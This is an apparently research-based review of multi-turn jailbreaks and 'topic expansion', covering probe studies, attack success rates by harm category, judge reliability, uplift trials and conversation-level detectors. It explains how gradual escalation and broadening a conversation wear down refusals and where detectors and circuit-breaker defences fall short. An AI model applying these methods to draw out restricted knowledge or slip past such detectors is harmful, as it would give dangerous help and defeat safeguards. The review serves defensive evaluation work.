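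Model judges can also overcount successful attacks. In a separate check, Hung and colleagues compared three model judges with human reviewers on 20 attack results from each of four models. The judges always counted at least as many successes as the reviewers. The gap was widest for GPT-5, where the reviewers counted 65% as successes and the judges counted 85% to 95%. DeepSeek-V3.2 was not one of the three judges, so its bias in the heatmaps could be larger or smaller. A bias that affected every pair equally would not remove the advantage of matched pairs.

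The study's setup also differs from topic expansion. Its automated user supplied one ready-made technical text, discussed it for about a turn and then made the harmful request. In topic expansion, the model writes most of the technical text in its own answers over many turns. Applying the result to such a conversation assumes that it matters little who wrote the context.

One experiment supports this assumption. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied five successful jailbreak conversations that used Crescendo, a gradual escalation method. Putting a whole conversation, including the model's earlier answers, into a single user message hardly changed the model's internal representations of the final answer. The two versions of Llama-3-8B they tested seem to process their own earlier answers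 much as they process text from the user.

### Evidence from inside the models

Bullwinkel and colleagues also measured how a model's representations change as a conversation gets longer. They first trained classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful answers from harmless ones using only the model's representations. The training examples were all single exchanges, and the probes were more than 99% accurate on new single exchanges. The researchers then gave the model the final harmful answer from each of the five conversations, keeping its wording fixed but varying the number of preceding turns.

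As the researchers added turns, the probe classified fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. In four of the five conversations, most of the change came with the first added turn. By the end, the model's representations of an answer it would have refused to give if asked directly were closer to those of harmless text. The researchers suggest that gradual escalation may work because no single message contains an openly harmful context, so the model's representations stay in the region where it normally complies.

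However, a probe trained on single exchanges might be unreliable on longer conversations. Any long history could shift the representations away from the probe's training examples, and the probe might then label them harmless by default. The experiment didn't include a control in which a harmful answer followed several turns on an unrelated topic, so it can't separate the effect of the earlier turns' topic from the effect of their number.

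Hung and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B. They had built an automated multi-turn attack that uses research material as context, and they report that it succeeded in 93% to 100% of attempts on seven models. To see why, they recorded Qwen3-8B's activations, the internal values that make up its representations, at one layer. They then reduced these values to a two-dimensional map in which similar queries lie close together.

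The attack's opening questions lay among ordinary harmless queries. Its later questions, which contained the harmful goal, fell between the harmless and the openly harmful queries, in what the researchers call a gray zone. Compliance did not stop at a sharp line. The most successful attack queries were near the region where the model refuses, and those that yielded little lay further away, probably because they were too mild to draw out anything harmful.

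The map makes an unreliable boundary easy to picture, but it reduces thousands of numbers to two, which discards most of the information. In a comparable plot for the standard version of Llama-3-8B, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the two dimensions captured only 6.7% of the variation. Qwen3-8B was also not one of the three models in the heatmaps, and the mapped queries came from a deliberate attack. Nobody has published such a map for a conversation that widens gradually into neighbouring fields.

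### Fluency as a sign of legitimacy

Hung and colleagues suggest that technical context moves a request towards the harmless side because models learn to treat technical fluency as a sign of good intentions. Most of the specialist writing in a model's training data comes from people with legitimate reasons for it, and later training rewards helpful answers to sophisticated questions. A model trained this way might be less likely to refuse a user who writes fluently about a technical subject.

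The idea is plausible, but the researchers present it as a hypothesis, and the heatmaps don't test it. A test would keep the subject fixed and vary how expert the text sounded, but all eight abstracts were fluent academic prose and only the subject changed. If fluency alone were responsible, mismatched abstracts should have worked about as well as matched ones. Matched abstracts worked better, which suggests a more specific cause, such as an association between a field's ordinary literature and its restricted part.

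### Safety training that concentrates on direct requests

Another explanation is that models have learned to refuse the kind of request that appears most often in their safety training. If most of the training examples are short and direct, a model may learn to recognize a blunt request for the sauce's ingredient but not how to respond when the same question comes up naturally in a discussion of fruit acids. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) found that most earlier jailbreak research focused on single prompts. It is harder to tell whether safety training had the same bias, because developers rarely publish their safety data in full.

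A defence called circuit breakers fine-tunes a model so that its representations of harmful content no longer resemble the original ones, which disrupts the model when it starts to produce such content. The harmful examples in this training are single exchanges. In the inventors' tests, single-turn attacks of kinds not used in training succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran 20 automated multi-turn Crescendo attacks for each of ten harmful goals against a model with this defence, 54.2% succeeded, only slightly fewer than without it.

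The two percentages come from different teams, attacks and goals, so their ratio means little. Each Crescendo attack could take up to ten turns and backtrack up to ten times. The researchers noted that their automated scores sometimes differed from their own judgement of success. But the small difference between the protected and unprotected models is hard to explain unless the defence transfers poorly from single exchanges to conversations.

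Pasting the whole conversation into one message made almost no difference to the representations, so the important gap seems to be between requests that stand alone and requests surrounded by related material. The phrase "single-turn" may therefore be misleading, and safety data with long but blunt conversations would not necessarily close the gap. Fine-tuning on examples where a harmful request follows an academic discussion did reduce the success of Hung and colleagues' attack on two models, as expected under this explanation, though most attempts still succeeded.

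### Length or organization

Context might weaken refusals simply because there is a lot of it. Li and colleagues tested this against the alternative that success depends on how the attacker arranges the harmful intent over the conversation. Their first experiment used 100 harmful goals and four models, with a limit of ten turns. The attacker made the request directly in one condition, reworded it after each refusal in another, and in a third began with safe, related subjects and gradually moved to more sensitive ones.

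Repetition added very little. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 12% for direct requests, 18% with repetition and 71% with gradual escalation. On Llama-3.3-70B, the rates were 5%, 9% and 44%. More queries alone therefore do not explain the result. But a history full of refused requests differs greatly from a pleasant conversation about a related subject, and may even encourage further refusals. The experiment does not show whether ten turns of harmless discussion in no particular order would have worked as well as escalation.

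Their second experiment comes closer to answering this. Before making each of 50 harmful requests, the attacker asked a series of auxiliary questions from a dataset that grades questions by malice. The number of turns stayed the same, but the questions either rose in malice, stayed low in malice or came in random order. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded.

| Earlier questions | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | Mistral | ChatGLM | Qwen2 | Llama-3 | Gemma-2-9B |
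|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising malice | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Low malice throughout | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Random order | 0.24 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

Rising malice did best or tied for best on every model. Li and colleagues cautiously conclude that the results are consistent with the organization of the context contributing something beyond its amount. The advantage is clearest on Llama-3 and Gemma-2-9B. On the two Vicuna models, low malice throughout did just as well. The random order did much worse on those models, perhaps because a severe question near the start led to a refusal that remained in the history.

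The row with low malice throughout is the most informative for topic expansion, because expansion need not escalate. Between 46% and 100% of the final requests in that row succeeded, and escalation made refusals even less reliable. The paper also reports relative gains, and the gain on Llama-3 without escalation is 0.46, the same as the final rate. If the gain is the final rate minus the starting rate, the success rate on Llama-3 rose from zero to almost half after mild questions alone.

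The smaller differences in the table may be noise. In a related experiment with the same models and dataset, Li and colleagues used an evenly rising schedule similar to the one in the first row. It reached 0.96 on ChatGLM and 0.68 on Llama-3, compared with 0.74 and 0.82 in the table. The gap between rising and low malice on ChatGLM is only 0.08, smaller than either of those differences. All seven models are also fairly old open models, and several were already weakly defended.

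*MultiBreak* reports that attacks succeed more often as the number of turns increases. Messages that looked benign alone became effective attacks as part of a dialogue, and in one category six-turn conversations improved on single prompts by 44.8%. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because a longer attack also gives the attacker more opportunity to arrange its messages, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of arrangement.

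Hung and colleagues used attention weights, which indicate how strongly each part of the input contributes as the model processes a token, to separate the effect of technical context from the effect of rewording. They compared 20 harmful requests in three forms: asked directly, asked after an academic discussion, and reworded to fit that discussion. Qwen3-8B gave the sensitive words high attention in the first two forms and much less when the request was reworded. In the example they print, the model refused the plain request even after the discussion. At least on this small model, technical context alone may therefore do little to make the model answer a bluntly worded question, and more when the question seems to belong to the conversation.

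In another ablation, Li and colleagues tested ActorAttack, a close relative of topic expansion that works through entities linked to its target. For each entity, the attacker plans a chain of questions leading towards the target. Adding entities raised the success rate on all three models tested, but by less each time. Removing the planning step lowered the rate substantially. If topic expansion behaves similarly, refusals depend less on how many neighbouring fields a conversation covers than on whether the questions lead from those fields towards the restricted subject.

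## Whether specialist requests are really more vulnerable

Comparisons between categories of harm give little support to the claim that broadening a conversation works better on requests that need specialist knowledge. The claim is plausible because specialist requests have more related material than most others. A user who wants a restricted detail of chemistry can talk for hours about industrial history and laboratory equipment, whereas a user who wants the model to write an insult has few related topics to discuss first. In Hung and colleagues' heatmaps, context from the same field also weakened refusals more than context from elsewhere.

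### What a fair test would need

The claim that specialist requests are more vulnerable could mean that they succeed more often than other requests after a broadened conversation, or that the conversation raises their success rate by more. Only the second meaning is about the effect of broadening. To test it, researchers need to know how often the model answers the same requests when asked directly, without the earlier conversation.

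Suppose the bakery chain's assistant protects two secrets: how the chain keeps its sourdough culture stable, which takes some microbiology to understand, and the street where the next shop will open, which anyone can understand. Testers ask for each secret both directly and after a broadened conversation. The results below are invented.

| Secret | Asked directly | After broadening | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
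| Sourdough culture | 5% | 35% | 30 points |
| Next shop | 20% | 50% | 30 points |

If *D* is the success rate for direct requests and *B* the rate after broadening, the extra effect on specialist requests (*s*) compared with others (*n*) is

extra effect = (*B*<sub>s</sub> − *D*<sub>s</sub>) − (*B*<sub>n</sub> − *D*<sub>n</sub>)

In the example this is zero, so broadening helped equally with both secrets, even though the assistant gives away the street more often. As a ratio, however, the sourdough rate rose by a factor of seven and the street rate by a factor of only two and a half. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results, especially if models rarely answer the specialist requests when asked directly.

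The strategy, models and judge also have to be the same for both groups of requests. Zhang and colleagues add a fixed budget, which limits turns, retries, exchanges with the target model and the number of strategies an attacker may sample. When they swapped individual parts of existing attacks, the part that writes the messages accounted for most of the variation in success. An attacker model that is weak in chemistry will probably write poor messages about it, which could lower the success rate for specialist requests even if the target model is poorly defended.

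Finally, someone who knows the field should rate how much specialist knowledge each request needs. A category label is a poor substitute because a request filed under "weapons" may call for a detailed procedure or for a few sentences of encouragement.

### Five conversation patterns and ten kinds of harm

*Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (Nihal, Wen and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this design in its range of requests but has no direct-request baseline for each category. An automated attacker held conversations of up to four turns with twelve models, pursuing 300 harmful goals, 30 in each of ten categories. It tried five conversation patterns on each goal: technical education, personal experience, hypothetical scenarios, information seeking and problem solving.

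Technical education and information seeking are most like topic expansion because both begin with general knowledge of a subject. But both then narrow quickly towards the goal, so they resemble gradual escalation at least as much.

Nihal and colleagues expected certain conversation patterns to work better for certain kinds of harm. They reason that a model learns from its training text which subjects usually appear in which settings. Malware often comes up in educational writing, for example, so a technical conversation should be a good way to approach it. This is close to the claim that specialist requests are more vulnerable, and their results allow a rough check of that claim.

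The paper reports results by category for eleven of the twelve models. The table gives the average success rate across those models and all five patterns, along with the rates for the most and least resistant models.

| Category | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 80% | 45–97% |
| Harassment and discrimination | 74% | 49–92% |
| Privacy | 74% | 41–97% |
| Sexual content | 73% | 38–95% |
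| Fraud | 72% | 41–99% |
| Malware and hacking | 67% | 25–96% |
| Economic harm | 66% | 35–93% |
| Expert advice | 65% | 36–90% |
| Government decision-making | 63% | 22–99% |
| Physical harm | 55% | 19–87% |

Malware is the most clearly technical category, and its average success rate is slightly below the overall 69%. Seven of the eleven models resisted malware goals better than their average goal. Disinformation, which takes little specialist knowledge to write, had the highest success rate. Physical harm had the lowest rate, or tied for the lowest, on nine models. Nihal and colleagues suggest that safety mechanisms recognize harmful instructions for action more reliably than attempts to extract harmful information.

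These rates were measured under attack, so they don't show how much the conversations increased them. Models may have refused malware requests more often without an attack, in which case malware's 67% could reflect a larger increase than disinformation's 80%. None of the ten categories covers chemistry, biology or weapons.

Comparing the patterns with one another avoids part of this problem, because each pattern was tested on the same goals. On malware, the technical pattern succeeded in 70% of attempts on average and the other four in 66%. Over all ten categories, it did slightly worse than the others, at 68% against 69%. This is a small advantage on malware, as predicted, but most of it comes from one model, Llama2-13B, on which the technical pattern reached 67% on malware while the others averaged 41%. Without that model, its lead on malware falls to one percentage point. The technical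 pattern had the highest or joint-highest malware rate on only three of the eleven models, and the lowest or joint-lowest on another three.

The paper nevertheless describes technical patterns as better suited to malware, but the individual results are too noisy to support this. With 30 goals, a success rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. For one category's rate of about 60%, Nihal and colleagues report a margin of 6 points, which would be about right for a rate measured across all 300 goals.

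On the second dataset, which contains 50 especially toxic requests, Gemini 2.0 Flash was most vulnerable to the personal pattern, at 58%, and less vulnerable to the technical one, at 42%. On the 300 goals, it was most vulnerable to the technical pattern and least vulnerable to the personal one. Because the ranking changed with the set of requests, these results are weak evidence of a general link between conversation style and field of knowledge.

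The models are also old. They include Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 2, and even Gemini 2.0 Flash is several generations behind the models companies now deploy. The attacker, Vicuna-13B, is an older and smaller open model that may have handled technical conversations badly.

### A baseline from MLCommons

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has published results with the missing baseline. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven hazard categories, to eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They then rewrote the same requests with known jailbreak techniques and sent them again.

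Each of these attacks is a single message with no conversation before it, so none of them is topic expansion. Their techniques include role play, encoded text and structured formats wrapped around the request. The benchmark can therefore show which categories lose the most protection under attack in general, but not how broadening a conversation would affect them.

The table gives the share of unsafe answers for seven of the categories and overall.

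| Hazard | Change in points | Asked directly | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | +15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | +14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | +11.59 | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Intellectual property | +8.60 | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Hate | +4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Privacy | +2.89 | 17.71% | 20.60% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |
| All eleven categories | +7.57 | 11.08% | 18.65% |

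Unsafe answers about indiscriminate weapons became almost five times as common, but this doesn't show that specialist requests are more vulnerable. Unsafe answers about violent crimes, which seldom require specialist knowledge, increased by more, both in percentage points and as a ratio. The final rate for weapons was also slightly below the average for all categories.

The attacks mostly evened out the differences between the eleven hazard categories. Unsafe rates ranged from about 2% to 20% before the attacks and from about 15% to 23% afterwards. Maple and colleagues explain that the requests models refuse most often have the most refusal behaviour for an attack to bypass. A category that starts near 20% also has less room to rise. Both explanations depend on how often the models refused before the attacks, and neither requires the request to be technical.

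The top of the ranking depends on a few answers. Each baseline rate comes from 192 answers (24 requests to each of eight models), so the 3.65% for weapons is seven unsafe answers and the 1.56% for violent crimes is three. With two fewer unsafe baseline answers about weapons, weapons would have shown the largest increase.

The eight models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Under attack, unsafe answers rose by about 21 points across all hazards for the three smaller models, but became less common for three of the five larger ones, perhaps because those models detected the jailbreaks or couldn't follow the rewritten requests. MLCommons doesn't publish each model's results by hazard, partly because the measurements are not yet accurate enough, so outsiders can't check whether the increase for weapons came mainly from the smaller models.

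The benchmark's definition of "unsafe" further complicates the comparison. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 2 on both legitimization (treating the harmful act as acceptable) and enablement (helping someone carry it out). For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe, so an answer that endorses an attack counts even if it contains no usable information. The 17.85% figure therefore can't be read as the rate at which models revealed specialist knowledge.

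### Guarded subjects and missing questions

Fields are harder to compare in deployed products because companies protect some subjects more heavily than others. Biology and chemistry often have dedicated classifiers, which can block an exchange even if the model itself would not have refused. If a company added such a classifier for the sourdough culture but not for the shop's street, testers would probably find the specialist secret safer. That result would reflect the classifier, and the model's own refusals might still be weaker on the specialist subject.

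Tests on models without these classifiers have the opposite limitation, since they show little about what a user could obtain from the finished product. Nihal and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments lacked the content filters, rate limits and human oversight that a company might use. Classifiers can also determine which models a study includes, as they did for Hung and colleagues' heatmaps.

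Another difficulty is that most benchmarks contain few requests that demand specialist answers. Hung and colleagues' heatmaps used one request about chemical weapons and one about virus synthesis. The 24 weapons requests in the MLCommons benchmark were probably simple, because reviewers preferred short, direct wording that they could easily rewrite for different attacks. An automated filter had already dropped every request that fewer than two of twelve test models answered unsafely. If models are especially careful with the most technical requests, that filter removed some of the most relevant ones.

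Categories named after expertise don't fill the gap either. MLCommons has one for specialized advice, covering financial, legal, medical and electoral questions, but its safety standard allows a full answer if the model adds a disclaimer. Maple and colleagues left this category out because someone using a jailbreak would ignore the disclaimer. Specialist and restricted knowledge only partly overlap, and topic expansion would have an advantage only where they do.

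This evidence does not prove that broadening works better on specialist requests. The MLCommons results fit a different pattern, in which attacks most weaken protection against hazards that models firmly refuse when asked directly, whether or not those hazards are technical. Technical requests may often belong to that group. A fair test could still find that specialist knowledge has an additional effect, but it would need many more technical requests and a way to tell whether the answers are correct.

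### When a judge mistakes detail for accuracy

A judge can usually assess a non-technical answer from the text alone. An insult, for example, is harmful as written. A technical procedure is harmful only if it works, and a judge may not be able to tell whether it does from the wording, because incorrect procedures can also have exact quantities, ordered steps and the right vocabulary.

Suppose the bakery assistant finally gives a recipe for the ginger cake, with weights to the gram, an oven temperature and a resting time. The recipe looks complete, but it has ten times too much raising agent, which makes the cake inedible. A model judge trained on many cake recipes might detect the error. But in a field where little reliable text is public, the judge may have no better information than the model it is judging, and may make the same mistakes.

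This weakness could bias the comparison between categories. If judges accept wrong technical answers as successes, specialist requests will seem more vulnerable than they are. The same error doesn't arise with insults or false news, because they don't have to be technically correct to count as successes.

Agreement between judges does little to remove the doubt. Nihal and colleagues chose GPT-3.5-turbo as their judge after comparing it with GPT-4o on 720 answers and finding that the two agreed 97.36% of the time. This is good evidence of consistency, but two models trained on similar text may accept the same plausible error, and the comparison did not include human experts.

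People also find usefulness hard to judge. In the MLCommons project, nine reviewers independently assessed 40 answers. They agreed more on whether an answer was unsafe (a reliability score of 0.88, where 1 would mean full agreement) than on how far it enabled harm (0.63).

Maple and colleagues measured their automated judge against human labels. It passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. These rates can't hold for the whole benchmark. A judge that flagged 37.9% of all safe answers would rate at least that share of answers unsafe, even for a perfectly safe model. The reported average under attack was only 18.65%. The answers used to check the judge must have been harder than usual, perhaps because they included fewer plain refusals. So nobody can use the published error rates to correct the results for weapons or any other hazard.

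### Scoring only the relevant evidence

Material irrelevant to the request can also mislead judges. A jailbreak may draw out a long answer full of role play, disclaimers and background, and a judge may mistake the model's willingness to talk for a successful jailbreak. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the judge first collect the parts of the answer that bear on the original question.

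Their method divides the work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions. One splits the answer into separate units of meaning, and another selects the units that seem relevant. Two more agents score this selection, from 0 to 1, for how well it answers the question (*s*<sub>rel</sub>) and how little unnecessary text it contains (*s*<sub>con</sub>). The combined score is

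quality = *s*<sub>rel</sub> − β(1 − *s*<sub>con</sub>)

where β sets the penalty for unnecessary text. The selecting agent revises its choice in response to this feedback until the score stops improving or the process reaches its limit. A final agent then sees only the selected evidence and decides whether it fully answers the question.

Huang and colleagues tested JailMeter on 330 answers that people had labelled, after removing outright refusals because those are easy to judge. It agreed with the labels on all but nine answers (97.27%). Eight existing methods scored between 29% and 81%.

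The gap is less dramatic than these figures suggest. Only 73 of the 330 answers were labelled as successes, so a judge that marked every answer as a failure would be right 77.88% of the time, and one of the eight methods did this. Another marked about 305 answers as successes, more than four times the labelled number. The labels also follow JailMeter's own definition of success, and some of the other methods were designed to measure something else, such as whether an answer breaks a safety policy.

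Under that definition, an answer succeeds if it addresses what the user wants and is complete, clear and on topic, even if it is incorrect. Evidence-based scoring would remove the bakery assistant's remarks about family tradition and keep the list of ingredients, but it would still accept the recipe with too much raising agent. An expert could check the shorter text more easily, which is useful for technical subjects.

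Another limitation for topic expansion is that Huang and colleagues score only the last answer of a multi-turn attack, so details the user collected earlier don't count. A smaller version of the judge, trained to imitate the full system, also gave much lower success rates than the original papers for some attacks that restate, divide or repeatedly revise a request. The questions in these attacks had often drifted so far from the original goal that the model's cooperative answers no longer fulfilled it. Broadened conversations could easily drift in the same way. Scoring such an answer as a failure is reasonable if the user wanted a complete reply, but it misses any useful clues in the answer, which a leakage measure would count.

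Correctness is easier to test on harmless questions with known answers. Huang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Nikolic and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse questions in easily checked subjects such as mathematics, then tested whether jailbreaks recovered the right answers. Huang and colleagues object that these subjects may not represent real malicious requests. Researchers could still use the design to study topic expansion by broadening a conversation around a harmless technical question that the model was trained to refuse, then checking its answer against the known one.

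### How experts assess uplift

Even a correct answer may tell a person nothing they couldn't have found with a search engine. Uplift is how much a model increases someone's ability to carry out a harmful task, so measuring it requires a comparison with people who have no model. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) show how to organize such a comparison. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

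The researchers, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, recruited 527 participants with limited knowledge of their assigned field. In chemistry, for instance, participants had to have taken at least one college-level course but not completed a degree. Each participant wrote a plan for a serious attack. Participants in the control condition could search the internet, and those in the other condition could use a model that had not yet been released.

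| Group | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Plans without the model | Revises the plan with the model |
| Control only | Plans without the model | Does not take part |
| Treatment only | Plans with the model | Does not take part |

This arrangement measures two effects. Generative uplift is the help a model provides in making a plan from scratch, measured by comparing the first-day plans of people with and without the model. Revisionist uplift is the help it provides in improving an existing plan, measured by comparing each crossover participant's two plans. In at least one field, the two effects moved significantly in opposite directions.

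Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. Technical specialists rated accuracy, completeness and the chance of success for each stage, while specialists in terrorism and security rated the practical side. Each plan received four to six assessments, with an extra expert brought in when the first scores differed too much.

Gupta and colleagues set the threshold for "material uplift" in advance, which prevented them from choosing a favourable measure after seeing the results. The improvement had to be statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures and had to cover at least 10% of the scale. It also had to meet both conditions for generative and revisionist uplift.

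The experts separately rated the quality of the model's instruction. The table shows how often the instruction reached the level of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, and whether the study found material uplift.

| Field | Instruction rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

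The chemical and radiological ratings are almost identical, but only the radiological plans met the threshold for material uplift. Expert-level instruction is therefore a poor guide to whether participants did better than they would have with a search engine. An attack success rate is even less direct evidence of this, because a model judge usually assesses the answer without an expert or a comparison group.

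The model may have helped even where the table has a "no", because each group had between 35 and 49 people in each field and a measure had to pass two tests to count. With the chemical plans, the model's help on the practical side of revision came close to the threshold. The experts' probabilities of success are projections, since nobody could ethically test the plans. After the study, the developer added training and content moderation to address the problems found, and the revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

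The experiment didn't test topic expansion, but its baseline is relevant. Much of what a model will say about neighbouring fields is also in textbooks and articles. If topic expansion provides uplift, it may come mainly from finding and connecting that material faster than by searching. To measure this, researchers could give one group only the permitted answers from broadened conversations and compare its work with that of a group using the internet.

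### From written plans to laboratory work

A written plan leaves out much of what makes laboratory work difficult, such as handling materials correctly and noticing when a step has failed. In a trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether models helped with the physical work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use language models from mid-2025 or only the internet, and had them attempt a series of biology tasks in a laboratory.

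The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four people (5.2%) in the group with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without. With so few completions, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on this measure.

The results for individual tasks were somewhat more favourable to the models. The group using them had a higher success rate in four of five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues combined the data and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have modestly reduced the chance of success or substantially increased it. Participants with models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

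These novices could ask for help directly because no safety classifiers blocked their requests, whereas a person relying on topic expansion would have to gather it indirectly. Topic expansion would therefore probably have given novices using models of that generation less practical help than the participants had. The result may not apply to newer models, or to trained people who have the laboratory skills and lack only a particular piece of information.

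## Detecting the pattern within one conversation

If each message in a conversation is acceptable alone, a safeguard has to judge the messages together. A conversation-level detector does this by estimating, after each turn, how likely it is that the conversation so far is an attack. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* writes this estimate as

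*p*<sub>t</sub> = Pr(attack | *C*<sub>≤t</sub>)

where *C*<sub>≤t</sub> is everything either side has written up to turn *t*. The detector raises an alarm at the first turn where *p*<sub>t</sub> reaches a threshold τ. A low threshold catches more attacks, and catches them earlier, but it also flags more harmless conversations. Any detector therefore needs two figures to describe it: the detection rate, which is the share of attacks it flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless conversations it flags.

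Researchers developed the three designs below against multi-turn attacks in general. Their results apply to topic expansion only by extension.

### A classifier that compares turns

The simplest approach is to join all the messages into one text and classify it. This takes a lot of computation for long conversations because a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chat models, compares every token with every other. For 24 messages of 256 tokens each, it makes about 37.7 million comparisons in every layer.

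In June 2026, researchers at the security company Zscaler described a two-level design that needs less computation. A small language model processes each message separately, which takes about 1.6 million comparisons per layer, and condenses it into a list of 768 numbers. A second network then compares these summaries, taking into account their order and who wrote each message. It can also refer back to individual words in any message. The detector outputs a probability and flags the conversation if it exceeds 0.5. It doesn't use the assistant's latest answer, so it can run before the assistant replies.

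The researchers trained the classifier on 98,626 conversations, 49% of them attacks, and tested it on another 14,038, including 5,856 attacks. The table compares it with some alternatives they tried.

| Detector | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Zscaler classifier | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, used as a detector | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Zscaler classifier, averaging the turns instead of comparing them | 75.6% | 4.6% |
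| Llama 3.3 70B, given only the last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |

The version that averages the turns is the most informative baseline because it processes each message with the same model. Comparing the turns instead of averaging them raised detection by 16.5 percentage points and reduced false alarms, which is good evidence that the relation between messages reveals attacks that the individual messages don't.

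The lead over Claude is harder to interpret. The Zscaler classifier was trained on conversations from several of the collections used in the test, including the four largest sources of harmless dialogue. The researchers removed duplicates, but a shared style could still have helped the classifier. More than half of the attacks in the test (3,211) were synthetic, and many followed strategies in the training data, so the classifier might detect a smaller share of attacks that use unfamiliar strategies.

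Topic expansion may be one of these. The researchers labelled a training conversation as an attack only if one of the assistant's answers contained harmful content. Under that rule, a conversation in which a rival learned Larkfield's souring ingredient from four harmless answers would be labelled safe. The classifier also processes at most 256 tokens of each message and only the latest 24 messages, or about twelve exchanges. Technical answers are often longer than 256 tokens, so a builder who wanted to detect accumulation would need a larger window.

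### A model that assesses the conversation before answering

*TRACE*, from August 2026, has the chat model itself write a structured assessment of the whole conversation before each answer, rather than using a separate classifier. The user sees only the answer. The model first lists any signs of manipulation, choosing from eleven cues and citing the turns where they occur. The cues include claims of authority, gradual escalation, splitting a task and approaching a target through a related subject. The model then makes the best case for an innocent reading of the conversation and the best case for an adversarial one, and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. Finally, it gives the conversation an overall score, which determines how it responds.

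| Score | Assessment of the conversation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | Answer fully |
| 2 | Sensitive subject, credible harmless purpose | Answer fully |
| 3 | Heading towards harm, but the current question can be answered safely | Answer in general terms |
| 4 | Disguised request for harmful content | Decline or redirect |
| 5 | Openly harmful | Decline or redirect |

Rating the innocent and adversarial readings separately is meant to keep the model from settling on one too early. A sensitive subject may make the adversarial reading fairly plausible, but the model can still answer fully if the innocent reading is more plausible.

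The middle score is especially relevant to topic expansion, where the specific details are what make an answer dangerous. Suppose a user has asked the bakery assistant about the spice trade, raising agents and the founder's apprenticeship, and now asks how bakers keep ginger from losing its flavour. With a score of 3, the assistant could explain the general principle and leave out anything specific to the chain's cake.

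The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to do this, using harmless conversations and conversations from five automated attack methods. When they tested it against seven attack methods with 120 harmful goals, the average attack success rate fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. For ActorAttack, the method most similar to topic expansion, the rate fell from 45.0% to 4.2%, or five goals out of 120. The two methods that were not used in training still succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with 80.8% and 48.3% against the original model.

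These figures measure how often attacks succeeded, not how often the model recognized them. The closest measure of detection is the share of attack turns on which the model noted at least one cue, which rose from 4% on the first turn to 85% by the seventh. The model answered 97% of first turns fully and declined 76% of seventh turns. Late recognition is acceptable against gradual escalation because the early answers contain little of value to the attacker, but in topic expansion the early answers may already contain what the user wants.

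The training seems to do little harm to honest users on the available tests. The trained model fully answered an average of 93.3% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 93.0% for the original. But these were single requests, so they don't test whether the model would mistake a long harmless conversation for an attack. The researchers also report that cues almost never appeared in harmless conversations. If those were mostly everyday dialogues, like most of the harmless training data, the finding is weak evidence about how often cues appear in specialists' conversations.

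It is unclear whether the model would recognize a user who broadens a conversation without ever narrowing it. Its instructions are to consider whether the conversation supports an adversarial reading or merely permits one. This sensibly protects the apprentice baker, but a thief who asked the same questions would probably also score 1 or 2. The assessment also adds an average of 251 tokens to each harmless turn and 521 to each turn of an attack.

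### Detection from internal gradients

A detector can also use the chat model's internal calculations. A method called GradSafe pairs the user's text with a compliant opening such as "Sure" and calculates a gradient, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that opening more likely. Harmful requests tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, at least for certain parameters. GradSafe stores the average direction for a set of known harmful requests and compares each new text with it:

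score(*x*) = cos(*g*(*x*), *g*<sub>unsafe</sub>)

Here *g*(*x*) is the gradient for the new text and *g*<sub>unsafe</sub> is the stored direction. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.

GradSafe was designed for single prompts. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it also works on dialogue. The researchers scored windows of consecutive user messages and gave each conversation the score of its highest window. They compared 537 jailbreak conversations written by people with 183 harmless conversations generated by a language model and 2,000 real ones from WildChat, a collection of chats with ChatGPT.

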